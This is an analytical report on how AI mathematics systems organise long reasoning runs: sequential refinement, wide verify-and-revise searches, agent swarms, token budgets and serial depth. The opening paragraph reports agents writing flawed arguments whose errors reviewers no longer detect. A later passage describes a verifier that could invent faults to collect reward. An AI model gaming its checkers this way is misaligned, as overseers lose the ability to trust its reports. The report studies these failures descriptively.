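More rounds of revision can also make an argument worse. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent can't repair a flaw, the pressure to satisfy the reviewers sometimes leads it to write an argument whose errors they no longer detect, though they call this relatively rare. In other cases the reviewers and the coordinator never agree, and the reasoning becomes more and more detached from the facts through endless revisions. Some of the serial depth in a very long run may therefore come from repeated attempts to rescue a bad idea.

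For benchmark tests, Zheng and colleagues gave the system 24 hours per problem, or 48 hours for problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. Most attempts finished well within the limit. The team set no cap on tokens or model calls and did not report totals, but said an attempt used roughly as many calls as a long AI-assisted programming session.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's two procedures

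The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 openly in November 2025. The company trained the model to write proofs and to grade them, scoring a complete proof 1, one with minor errors 0.5 and one with fatal errors 0. Shao and colleagues describe two ways of running it on hard problems.

The simpler method is sequential refinement. The model often can't finish a rigorous proof within its limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt, and it may find faults in its draft but have too few tokens left to fix them. The software then gives the model its previous proof and self-evaluation and asks for a better version. A thread stops when the model gives its own proof a perfect score or reaches the maximum number of attempts. The largest test ran 32 independent threads per problem, with up to eight attempts each. Each thread therefore had a serial depth of at most 8 × 128,000 = 1.02 million tokens,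 and the total work per problem was at most 32 times that, or 32.8 million tokens.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a much wider search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem independently.
2. It checks each proof 64 times in separate calls, and the average of the scores ranks the proof.
3. The system takes the 64 highest-ranked proofs and pairs each one with eight of its error reports, chosen at random with a preference for reports that found a fault.
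4. For each of the 512 pairs, the model writes one refined proof, which joins the pool.
5. The search returns to the third step until a proof passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds of refinement are over.

The ranking and the stopping rule seem to require 64 checks of every refined proof, though Shao and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

The large number of checks compensates for the weakness of each one. Suppose a single check has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a subtle flaw. One check would pass the flawed proof 95 per cent of the time, while 64 independent checks would all miss the flaw about 4 per cent of the time. But a round can produce 512 flawed proofs, of which about 19 would pass. The true number could be higher, because the same model makes all the checks and tends to miss the same flaws. A wider search gives a wrong proof more chances to pass, so it needs stricter checking. According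 to Shao and colleagues, this was not a serious problem in practice. When experts graded the highest-scoring proofs, they found that the problems the model had fully solved were those whose proofs passed all 64 checks. For the others, the model usually identified real faults in its own work.

### Total work and serial depth in the wide search

By these figures, the first stage uses 64 calls to write proofs and 64 × 64 = 4,096 to check them. Each round of refinement adds 512 proofs and 512 × 64 = 32,768 checks. The longest sequence of dependent calls starts with one proof and one check, and each round adds one refinement and one check to it.

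| Rounds of refinement | Proofs written | Checks | Total calls | Calls on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,160 | 2 |
| 1 | 576 | 36,864 | 37,440 | 4 |
| 4 | 2,112 | 135,168 | 137,280 | 10 |
| 16 | 8,256 | 528,384 | 536,640 | 34 |

A full search makes about 537,000 calls, of which 34 lie on the longest path, a ratio of nearly 15,800 to 1. More than 98 per cent of the calls are checks. The model writes 8,256 proofs, of which 17 lie on any one path, so the ratio excluding checks is still 486 to 1.

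Shao and colleagues do not report the average length of a call, so the token counts are less certain. If every call used the full 128,000 tokens, total work would be 68.7 billion tokens and serial depth 4.35 million. Actual calls are probably shorter, especially the checks. If a proof took 50,000 tokens and a check 10,000, lengths chosen here only for illustration, total work would be about 5.7 billion tokens and serial depth 1.02 million.

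At 50 tokens a second, a single stream would take more than three and a half years to write 5.7 billion tokens. With enough machines, the search would take five hours and 40 minutes, the time needed for its longest path. A single chain of 1.02 million tokens would take just as long and would roughly fill one of the context windows available in 2026, but it would contain only about 1/5,600 as many tokens as the search. The search uses the rest to try alternatives and for checking.

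The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. A problem had a serial depth of two calls if one of the first 64 proofs passed every check, and 34 if it needed all 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues do not report how many rounds each problem took, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the later rounds were important.

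### What passes from one round to the next

| System | Width | Rounds | Length of a thread | Text carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Not given | Until approval or an unstated limit | Not given | The solution, if it needs only minor fixes |
| Deep Think with a chain of checks | Not given | Number of checks not given | Not given | Not given |
| AI co-mathematician | One or more workstreams per goal | Until all reviewers approve, or a time limit | No cap on tokens | Reports, files, reviewers' comments and records of failures |
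| DeepSeekMath-V2, sequential refinement | 32 threads | Up to 8 attempts | Up to 128,000 tokens an attempt | The previous proof and the model's evaluation of it |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, wide search | 64 proofs, then 512 a round | Up to 16 after the first stage | Average not given | One proof and one error report |

In both of DeepSeek's procedures, each later attempt starts a fresh chain of thought from a finished proof. The model sees that proof but not the reasoning behind it, which may have included ideas it tried and dropped. It can keep the argument and repair one step, or discard the argument altogether.

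DeepSeek instructs the model to present its best partial solution and honestly describe the faults it could not fix, and warns it that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct. The next attempt can then start from the draft's list of unresolved faults, which the model would otherwise have to find again.

Accurate scores are enough for best-of-n selection, but a loop that revises proofs also needs accurate error reports. A verifier rewarded only for predicting the right score can invent a fault in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward, and the invented fault would then misdirect the next revision. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and made its verdict part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports, as measured by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of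 the scores stayed the same.

The wide search also limits how threads can share results. Each refinement call receives only one proof and one report, and the search as described has no step that could combine the right lemma from one draft with the right overall strategy from another. Threads affect one another only through the ranking, which determines which proofs are refined further. Every finished proof descends from just one of the original 64, so the process is closer to repeated best-of-n than to a search that combines results across threads.

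Newer agents share more information between reasoning threads, and *Turing Agent* (2026) surveys several of them. Danus coordinates parallel workers through a graph of facts, and a separate verifier reviews each fact before the workers build on it. RMA stores revisions of a proof, unresolved issues and notes on the literature, and uses them to prepare the context for each new reasoning task. Ansatz keeps facts, plans and counterexamples, and can reuse its experience on later problems. Rethlas extends the basic loop of writing and reviewing by retrieving theorems and recursively splitting the problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a mathematician's account of current agents, compares Rethlas to one mathematician with a referee, and Danus to a group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert.

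A fact graph lets a new thread build on proven lemmas, as a good summary does. The length of its longest path, from the given assumptions to the final theorem, is also a more meaningful measure of depth than a token count, because it includes only results that later steps used and leaves out failed attempts and repeated checks.

A shared graph can also spread errors. *Turing Agent* notes that Danus and Ansatz accept intermediate claims after review by a language model, which is not formal proof checking. If each accepted claim had an independent 2 per cent chance of being false, a theorem that rested on 30 of them would have a 45 per cent chance of depending on at least one false claim. A proof that builds on many earlier results therefore needs a more reliable verifier than one that builds on few.

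### Tests that vary the rounds or the width

Among these papers, only Shao and colleagues varied the number of rounds on its own. They took the 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, kept 32 threads per problem, and raised the maximum number of sequential attempts from one to eight. The average score of a thread's final proof improved substantially as the maximum rose. Running many threads also helped, since the proof that the model rated highest of the 32 scored significantly higher than the average thread's proof.

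More rounds and more threads therefore both helped, but the test doesn't show which is the better use of a fixed number of tokens, because a thread with up to eight attempts can use more tokens than a thread with one. Shao and colleagues do not report the fair comparison, which is one thread with eight attempts against the best of eight threads with one attempt each. DeepSeek's own verifier also graded the proofs, by majority vote over 32 checks, so part of the improvement might come from proofs that satisfy that verifier better without being more correct.

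Google's scaling tests come closer to testing the effect of more threads. Feng and colleagues write that Deep Think's parallel thinking let them adjust the amount of computation flexibly, which suggests that they added threads, though they don't say whether thread length also changed. They ran the model once per problem at each level of computation. On 30 hard olympiad-style problems, accuracy rose over several orders of magnitude of computation and then levelled off. On doctoral-level exercises, the scores in Luong and Mirrokni's plot rose unevenly from zero to about 38 per cent. Mathematicians who assessed the output found that errors and hallucinations undermined the longer arguments that research requires, and the team concluded that more computation alone would not be enough.

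Aletheia adds the loop to this setting. Feng and colleagues compared it with Deep Think on the same base model and found that it scored higher than Deep Think did at any level of computation, including levels above Aletheia's. On the olympiad-style set, Aletheia scored 93 per cent and Deep Think about 90. The set has 30 problems, each run once, so the gap equals roughly the marks for one problem. On the doctoral exercises, Aletheia scored about 46 per cent and Deep Think 38.

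In a second comparison, Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computation per problem on average. That result probably exaggerates Aletheia's advantage, because Google included only problems that Aletheia had solved, which excluded any that only Deep Think could solve. On the prompts behind five research papers, with similar computation, Deep Think reproduced the essential help for three, although its bound for one of them was weaker.

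These comparisons support the idea that some of a fixed budget is better spent on checking and revising than on more parallel exploration. They are weaker evidence about serial depth, because Aletheia differs from Deep Think in its prompts, separate verification and option of giving up, as well as in its number of sequential steps, and Feng and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Huang and Yang's open pipeline, which solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and far outperformed the same models without it. That comparison doesn't isolate serial depth either, because it switches the whole loop on or off.

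The AI co-mathematician's results reflect even more changes at once. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a record at the time, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19 per cent. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel branches, the enforced reviews and the tools. But the base model normally runs in a test program with a hard limit on tokens, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work for 48 hours. On one problem from an internal test, it reduced a question about tilings to a logic puzzle, then wrote and ran code to solve it with standard software, while the base model attempted a purely theoretical solution.

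### Published designs and private systems

A published design may not be the best system a company has. Google's co-mathematician, for example, was not the company's strongest mathematical system when it appeared. It uses ordinary calls to Gemini and Deep Think, and Zheng and colleagues write that adding Aletheia would make it considerably more powerful but require more computation.

These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Feng and colleagues, Google cut the computation that Deep Think needed for the same olympiad-level performance by a factor of about 100 between July 2025 and January 2026. At extreme scale and with simple prompts, the newer model also solved problem six of the 2025 olympiad, which the gold-medal version had failed, although the problem had been public for six months. A system that needs a wide search one year might need only a few threads the next. DeepSeek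 relied on repeated refinements partly because each attempt was limited to 128,000 tokens, and a model that can write a million tokens in one response might do the same work in one chain.

Published designs may also overrepresent loops. A generate-verify-revise loop is a program outside the model, with parts that researchers can describe in a paper and other teams can copy. A model that had learned to reason for a million tokens without help would have no such parts, so its developer could describe its training but would have little to write about the structure of a run. The lack of papers about very long single chains is therefore only weak evidence that companies do not use them.

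## Research runs with reported retries, agents and tokens

During 2026, OpenAI and Google also published accounts of particular research runs, but these vary in how useful they are as evidence of how the runs were structured. OpenAI gave totals for agents, tokens and messages for its largest run, on the Navier–Stokes equations in September. For its earlier results, it either mentioned retries and human choices without giving numbers, or gave a cost and little else.

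### First Proof and a week of retries

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research under the name First Proof, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts. They had proved the lemmas but not published the proofs, and entrants had a week to find their own. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the round as an informal experiment. Entrants ran their own systems, nobody verified that the systems had worked without help, and the verdicts came from informal discussion.

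OpenAI entered First Proof with an internal model that it was still training. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher James R. Lee, who said the goal of the training was a model that "can think continuously for many hours" and remain confident in its conclusions. The post gives no running time for any of the ten attempts. At 50 tokens a second, a chain fills a context window of 1.05 million tokens in 5.8 hours. To think for ten hours at that speed, a model would need a larger window than the leading developers sell, or would have to summarize its earlier reasoning along the way.

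The model also changed during the week. According to Lee, it solved problems 9 and 10 on the first weekend and at least three more as training went on, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. When a later version solves a problem that an earlier one failed, the success may come from the extra training or from the extra attempt.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts to submit.

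These steps resemble parts of the automatic systems. A suggested strategy acts as a very short summary, written by someone who has seen which attempts went well. The new attempt depends on the old one, so the nominal serial depth grows, but the new attempt receives almost none of the earlier reasoning. Choosing among a few attempts is best-of-n selection with a human judge, and it can change a score a lot. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of proving each lemma in one attempt, it would prove three out of ten on average with one attempt each, and between six and seven with three attempts each, provided the judge always recognises a correct proof.

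OpenAI eventually judged that five of its ten attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had also expected its attempt at problem 2 to be correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other analysis. The staff who judged the attempts had therefore accepted at least one wrong proof.

Nobody can now work out how much each kind of help contributed. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI's researchers kept no clear records of the transcripts. They later devised a prompting method that they said would give similar results without human intervention, but tested it on only one of the proofs. OpenAI called the effort a fast sprint and said its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation would require.

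### Aletheia on the same ten problems

Google's agent Aletheia, which generates, checks and revises proofs in a loop, also entered. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that it solved six of the ten problems within the time allowed, according to a majority of the experts they consulted. The experts disagreed only about problem 8. InfoQ (2026) reports that Aletheia received the raw text of each problem, with no human hints or dialogue. Google published the raw prompts and outputs.

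| | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Staff sometimes suggested strategies from earlier attempts | The raw text of the problem |
| Help with drafts | Expert feedback and exchanges with ChatGPT | An automatic loop of checking and revising |
| More than one attempt | "A few" for some problems | At least two proofs of problem 7 |
| Published record | Ten proof attempts, with later examples of prompts | Raw prompts and outputs |
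| Problems judged solved | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Aletheia's entry also involved more than one attempt. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) analyses two of its proofs of problem 7, labelled 7A and 7B. 7A contains two arguments, the first with a well-hidden fatal error and the second dependent on the first. 7B is valid. Since the experts counted problem 7 as solved, the credit must rest on 7B, so the score for this problem reflects the better of two proofs. Any checks Aletheia ran on 7A missed the error.

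The two entries have only three solved problems in common (5, 9 and 10), and together they solved eight of the ten. Picking the better result for each problem would therefore have beaten either entry, even though the two systems were probably close in overall ability. The six-to-five score doesn't show that Aletheia's automatic loop works better than OpenAI's retries, because the models, the amount of human help and the graders all differed. Feng, Jung and colleagues also call their work a limited study by the Aletheia team that does not represent all of Google's efforts on First Proof.

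### A disproof in May and ten results in August

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal reasoning model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős expected that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane could grow only slightly faster than n. According to the blogger vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows like n^(1+ε), where ε is a fixed positive number.

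OpenAI mentioned this result again on 1 August, when it released proofs for ten more open problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the May disproof in one sentence as a discovery made while evaluating an unreleased model. An evaluation usually runs a model on many problems, so the disproof may be one success among many attempts, but the sentence doesn't give the number of attempts, the length of the run or the number of threads.

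The ten August results came from an internal version of the model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. They cover topics from sphere packing to group theory, and OpenAI said that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal version of each in Lean. For each result, OpenAI also released what it called a model's narration of its thinking process.

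A narration is a model's written account of its reasoning, not the raw chain. It can put ideas in a sensible order, leave out failed approaches and combine the work of several threads into one story. A run with one thread and a run with a hundred could therefore produce similar narrations, and a narration's length doesn't indicate the length of the chain behind it. Readers may learn from a narration which ideas mattered to the proof, but they cannot use it to measure serial depth or width.

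The cost would be a better clue, but people have interpreted it in two ways. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens required to solve "these problems" at about 2,000 dollars, based on the public rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This most naturally means a total for all ten problems, or about 200 dollars each. Willison (2026) took it to mean less than 2,000 dollars per problem, which would make the total up to ten times as large.

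The difference affects how many threads the runs probably used. Willison later calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost 15 million dollars at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, or 50 dollars per million tokens. At that price, used here only for scale, 200 dollars buys 4 million output tokens and 2,000 dollars buys 40 million. A lower price for Sol would buy more, and any charges for input would leave less. At 50 tokens a second, a single thread could write 4 million tokens in 22 hours, passing through about four context windows, but would need more than nine days to write 40 million. If each proof took 4 million tokens, it could have come from one long thread with a few restarts. If each took 40 million, the system almost certainly used many threads, unless OpenAI let it run for over a week or had a much faster model.

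Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. The model did not solve it, but it proved that more than 66 per cent of the zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from about 42 per cent. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, directed about 60 subagents (agents that another agent starts) and wrote about 31 million tokens. That averages 52,000 tokens per idea, or 517,000 per subagent. The latter would fit in one of the million-token windows of 2026, so much of the work probably went into pursuing many lines of reasoning rather than one long one. The total is close to the higher reading of OpenAI's token use, though the two companies' problems and models were different.

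OpenAI's "tokens needed to find solutions" could mean all the tokens it spent on the ten problems or only those in the successful attempts. If one attempt in five succeeded, the second meaning would understate the spending on the solved problems by a factor of five. Under either reading, the figure may leave out failures on other problems. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without finding a solution.

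### How OpenAI organised the Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

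OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run that began on 1 September and covered all the open Millennium problems and a few others. OpenAI used a new internal model, which it said was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and divided its agents into groups. Agents could message others in their own group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D. This is trial parallelism on a large scale, since one success would be enough.

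OpenAI also gave agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and showed that a smooth Euler flow can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so it moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. During the effort, it also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

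OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each. It then sent follow-up prompts based on these insights to groups including the one that found the proof. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between the teams. One of them, Dan Roberts, compared their role to that of a bumble bee carrying information from group to group. People therefore helped share ideas between the groups, although it is unclear from OpenAI's post how much they chose and how much Codex did.

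> Euler group → Euler solution → new prompts → groups of agents → Codex collects insights → follow-up prompts → groups of agents → proof → Lean version

The proof arrived on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The agents that found the Euler solution took about 50 of those hours, so work that built on it can have lasted at most about 38 hours. Other groups in the run were already working on Navier–Stokes before the Euler proof was finished, but thousands of agents then received that proof and began new reasoning from it.

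The Euler solution probably took far fewer tokens than the rest of the work. A hundred agents worked on it for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. If each wrote 41 tokens a second, the average derived below for the larger run, they produced about 740 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the Navier–Stokes total. Yet this small group, working on a more tractable problem, changed the direction of the much larger search. A single long chain or a set of independent threads working only on Navier–Stokes would not have had the Euler solution.

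### Averages from the published totals

OpenAI gave four figures for the Navier–Stokes run. The group that found the proof had "on the order of 10,000" agents working at the same time, the run lasted 88 hours, and the agents working on the problem wrote approximately 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Simple division gives these averages:

| Quantity | Calculation | Average |
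|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | 13 million |
| Speed of each agent | 13 million ÷ 316,800 seconds | 41 tokens a second |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 | 270 |
| Tokens per message sent | 130 billion ÷ 2.7 million | about 48,000 |
| Time between an agent's messages | 88 hours ÷ 270 | about 20 minutes |

One stream of text at 41 tokens a second would take about 100 years to reach 130 billion tokens, so the run must have used a very large number of streams in parallel, whatever the exact number of agents.

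The other averages are rougher. The 10,000 agents are those in the winning group, while the 130 billion tokens appear to cover all of OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, including groups that worked on versions A and B. If there were more agents in total, each wrote less on average. Many agents also joined after the Euler result and would have had to write faster to produce the same total. The phrase "on the order of" also leaves considerable room in either direction.

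| Assumption | Tokens per agent | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents for all 88 hours | 13 million | 41 |
| 10,000 agents for the last 38 hours only | 13 million | 95 |
| 20,000 agents in all groups for 88 hours | 6.5 million | 21 |
| 30,000 agents in all groups for 88 hours | 4.3 million | 14 |

The average speed of 41 tokens a second also includes the time an agent spends waiting for its code to run or for a reply, so its model must have produced text faster than that while writing. The average is already close to the normal output speed of public flagship models, so either OpenAI's internal model was faster than those or the agents wrote almost without a break.

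What counts as one agent is also unclear. The figure is for agents running at the same time, and some may have finished and been replaced. When OpenAI switched to the newer version of its model, an agent may have kept its notes, kept its whole context or started again.

The cost estimates fit the totals. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". At the public GPT-6 Astra price that Willison used, the 130 billion output tokens would cost 6.5 million dollars. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would pay several million to about ten million dollars, and a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was closer to one million.

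### Windows, restarts and messages

No context window on public sale could hold 13 million tokens of an agent's own writing. At the average speed, an agent would fill a window of 1.05 million tokens in about seven hours, and it would need at least 13 such windows by the end. The 4.3 million tokens in the lowest row of the table would need five. The real number of windows was probably higher, because the messages, web pages and program output that agents read also take up room.

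However many agents there were, 130 billion tokens would fill at least 124,000 context windows of 1.05 million tokens each. If the agents were long-lived, each restarted many times from summaries or notes, and if they were short-lived, OpenAI's system must have started well over 100,000 of them. In both cases the reasoning consisted of a very large number of separate chains, unless the internal model had a window far larger than any developer has advertised.

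Serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of dependent tokens, cannot exceed what one thread could write in 88 hours. That is 15.8 million tokens at 50 tokens a second and 63 million at 200. The total number of tokens was more than 8,000 times this limit at the lower speed and about 2,000 times at the higher. The true depth could be much smaller, because the proof may have come from a few late attempts that used little of the earlier work.

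The average agent wrote 48,000 tokens, more than 30,000 English words, for each message it sent. If a typical message had 500 tokens, a length chosen only for illustration, about 1 per cent of what the agents wrote went to other agents. Their work looks more like thousands of people who each reason alone for 20 minutes and then send a note than like one continuous conversation. The pattern may have been very uneven, though, with a few coordinators sending most of the messages, and the average would not show this.

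Each agent must also have seen only some of the messages. At 500 tokens each, 2.7 million messages come to 1.35 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window more than 1,200 times. The system therefore needed smaller teams, coordinators or some way of passing on only the important results. OpenAI doesn't describe how the system routed messages, although this would determine whether a lemma proved by one agent reached the agents that could use it.

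Agents on the other problems seem to have shared less. OpenAI reported 300 billion output tokens and 4.9 million messages across everything it attempted. Subtracting the Navier–Stokes share leaves 170 billion tokens and 2.2 million messages, or one message per 77,000 tokens. Navier–Stokes agents sent about 1.6 times as many messages per token. They may have had more worth sharing once they had the Euler solution, or larger groups may need more coordination.

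### How the proof divides into parts

The finished proof is another clue, because separate threads can more easily build a proof that splits into parts. Gusev and Bernal Neira put OpenAI's report at 166 pages. At 500 words a page, that is roughly 100,000 to 140,000 tokens, which would fit several times over in a million-token context window. The run wrote about a million tokens for each token of the final proof. The run's size reflects searching for the argument, checking and duplicated work far more than the argument's length.

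Two mathematicians at Fudan University have rewritten the proof more readably in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a swirling flow that speeds up without limit but does not quite satisfy the equations. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels most of the error, then repeats a cycle of corrections. Each cycle leaves a smaller error, until the remainder is smooth enough to count as an ordinary outside force.

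The second paper needs only six properties of the flow from the first. A thread could therefore work on the pulses after reading a few pages about the flow, without the reasoning that produced it. Constructing the flow also requires knowing about the pulses, which can cancel only errors that point in certain directions. The first part must construct a flow whose error meets that condition, and someone working on the flow alone would not know which condition to aim for.

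If the agents found the proof in roughly this form, it needed several steps that depended on one another, but short messages could have passed along what each step required. A proof with this kind of depth does not need a single unbroken chain of reasoning. However, Lei and Ren wrote their account afterwards and simplified some steps, so the clean division between steps may partly come from how they presented the proof.

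As of December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute has said that the Navier-Stokes problem "has apparently been settled". OpenAI's Lean code supports the theorem, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code does not follow the written proof. UA.News, relaying a BBC report in *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, says that people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November.

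The mismatch also affects how to interpret the last stage of the run, when GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours on the Lean version. In one lemma, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function to control the result, and the Lean code needs five, because the two sum different series. In another place, Bastounis and colleagues found a different bound supported by a different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the problem is unlikely to be fatal, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs. If so, some of those 17 hours would count as further reasoning that started from the written proof and departed from it, rather than transcription.

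### Successes and the attempts behind them

A company that reports a success after a long run usually leaves out the equally long runs that failed. This is best-of-n selection at the level of whole problems. If long runs succeed only occasionally, a list of successes makes them look more effective than they are.

The Navier–Stokes announcement is better than most in this respect because it includes the total for all the problems. About 57 per cent of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some of those presumably went to the Euler result, and the rest to problems for which the announcement reports no solution. The allocation was also a form of selection, because OpenAI spread its agents over many problems, looked at early results and moved resources to the one that seemed closest to a solution. If another, easier problem had been solved first, the 88 hours might have ended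 with a different theorem or with none.

OpenAI called its August list "a selection of ten results" and did not say how many problems the model had tried. Google did report this figure for Aletheia, which autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. At that rate, ten solutions would take about 1,750 attempts. Astra is a newer model and was probably far more successful, but its success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

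First Proof fixed the list of problems in advance, so neither company could drop the ones it failed. It did not limit the number of attempts at each problem, and the organisers changed that for their second round, held from March to June 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system themselves, gave each one 24 hours for ten new problems, allowed no interaction after the start and required a log of input, output and reasoning tokens. At least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

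Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs built by academic teams to call public models many times. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that a harness can improve the mathematical quality of its base model's output, but at a substantial cost. This is the clearest independent evidence from these challenges that harnesses help, although a harness may add both width and serial depth.

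The same round does not isolate the effect of longer thinking. During problem selection, several public models each had 30 minutes per problem and solved none of the final ten. In the test itself, with a limit of 24 hours for the whole set, seven of the ten received a passing answer from at least one system. But the organisers had deliberately chosen problems that the first models failed, and they could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in that screening. The later systems differed in their models and harnesses as well as in their time limits. The total of seven problems also combines the results of all four systems, so each problem had up to four answers that could pass.

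## When one long chain beats many short ones in theory, and when it does not

The runs that companies have described differ in width, serial depth and total work all at once, so they can't show whether any of them needed a long chain. Theory can show what would make one necessary. When each step depends on the results of earlier steps, one long chain can solve problems that no practical number of short chains can. Many short chains do as well, and finish sooner, when one lucky attempt is enough. A hard proof usually has some parts that depend on earlier steps and others that a lucky attempt can solve.

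### Steps that have to wait

Rule 110 is a simple model of computation in which a row of cells, each on or off, produces the next row. Eight fixed rules determine each new cell from the three cells above it. With enough processors, a computer can work out a whole row at once, but it can't start row 500 until it has row 499. Another processor could guess row 500 and continue from there, but a row of 100 cells has about 10^30 possible patterns. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* makes the more general point that a shallow computation can often replace a deep one, but only by becoming exponentially wider, which soon makes it impractical.

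The paper contrasts this with easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

### A theorem about voting

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for language models in *Let Me Think!*. Their task uses a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), made up of two separate pieces. The model receives the edges in random order, a starting vertex s and two targets, and must identify which target is in the same piece as s. A random guess is right half the time.

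Suppose the graph has n vertices. According to the theorem, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can solve every such problem with one chain whose length grows as some fixed power of n. If the chains instead have a length that doesn't grow with n, a majority vote over n¹⁰ of them, or any other fixed power of n, does essentially no better than a coin flip.

For the long chain, the proof relies on an earlier result that a transformer can imitate any ordinary program if its chain is as long as the program's running time. The chain can then search outwards from s until it reaches a target. The proof that voting fails has four steps:

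1. A transformer writes each token in a fixed number of layers, so a circuit with a fixed number of layers can imitate it closely. The circuit uses AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and theorists call this class of circuits TC⁰.
2. A chain of 50 tokens amounts to 50 such circuits stacked on top of each other, which is still a fixed number of layers.
3. A majority vote over all the chains adds one more gate. The whole arrangement is therefore a single very wide circuit whose depth doesn't grow with n.
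4. Complexity theorists conjecture that no such circuit can decide whether two vertices of a graph are connected. If the vote worked, the conjecture would be false.

The conjecture is standard but unproven. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that for infinitely many sizes the vote fails on at least one graph, but a vote might do well on most others. The theorem's short chains are extremely short, with "constant length". A thread of 100,000 tokens doesn't meaningfully fit that description for a graph of 34 vertices, the size of the example that Mirtaheri and colleagues print.

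### Where the exponential gap comes from

This first theorem shows only that the number of short chains must grow faster than any fixed power of n. The exponential gap in the paper's subtitle, *A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*, comes from a separate result about a simplified model of reasoning. In that model, an algorithm starts at s, and each step reveals the neighbours of one already discovered vertex.

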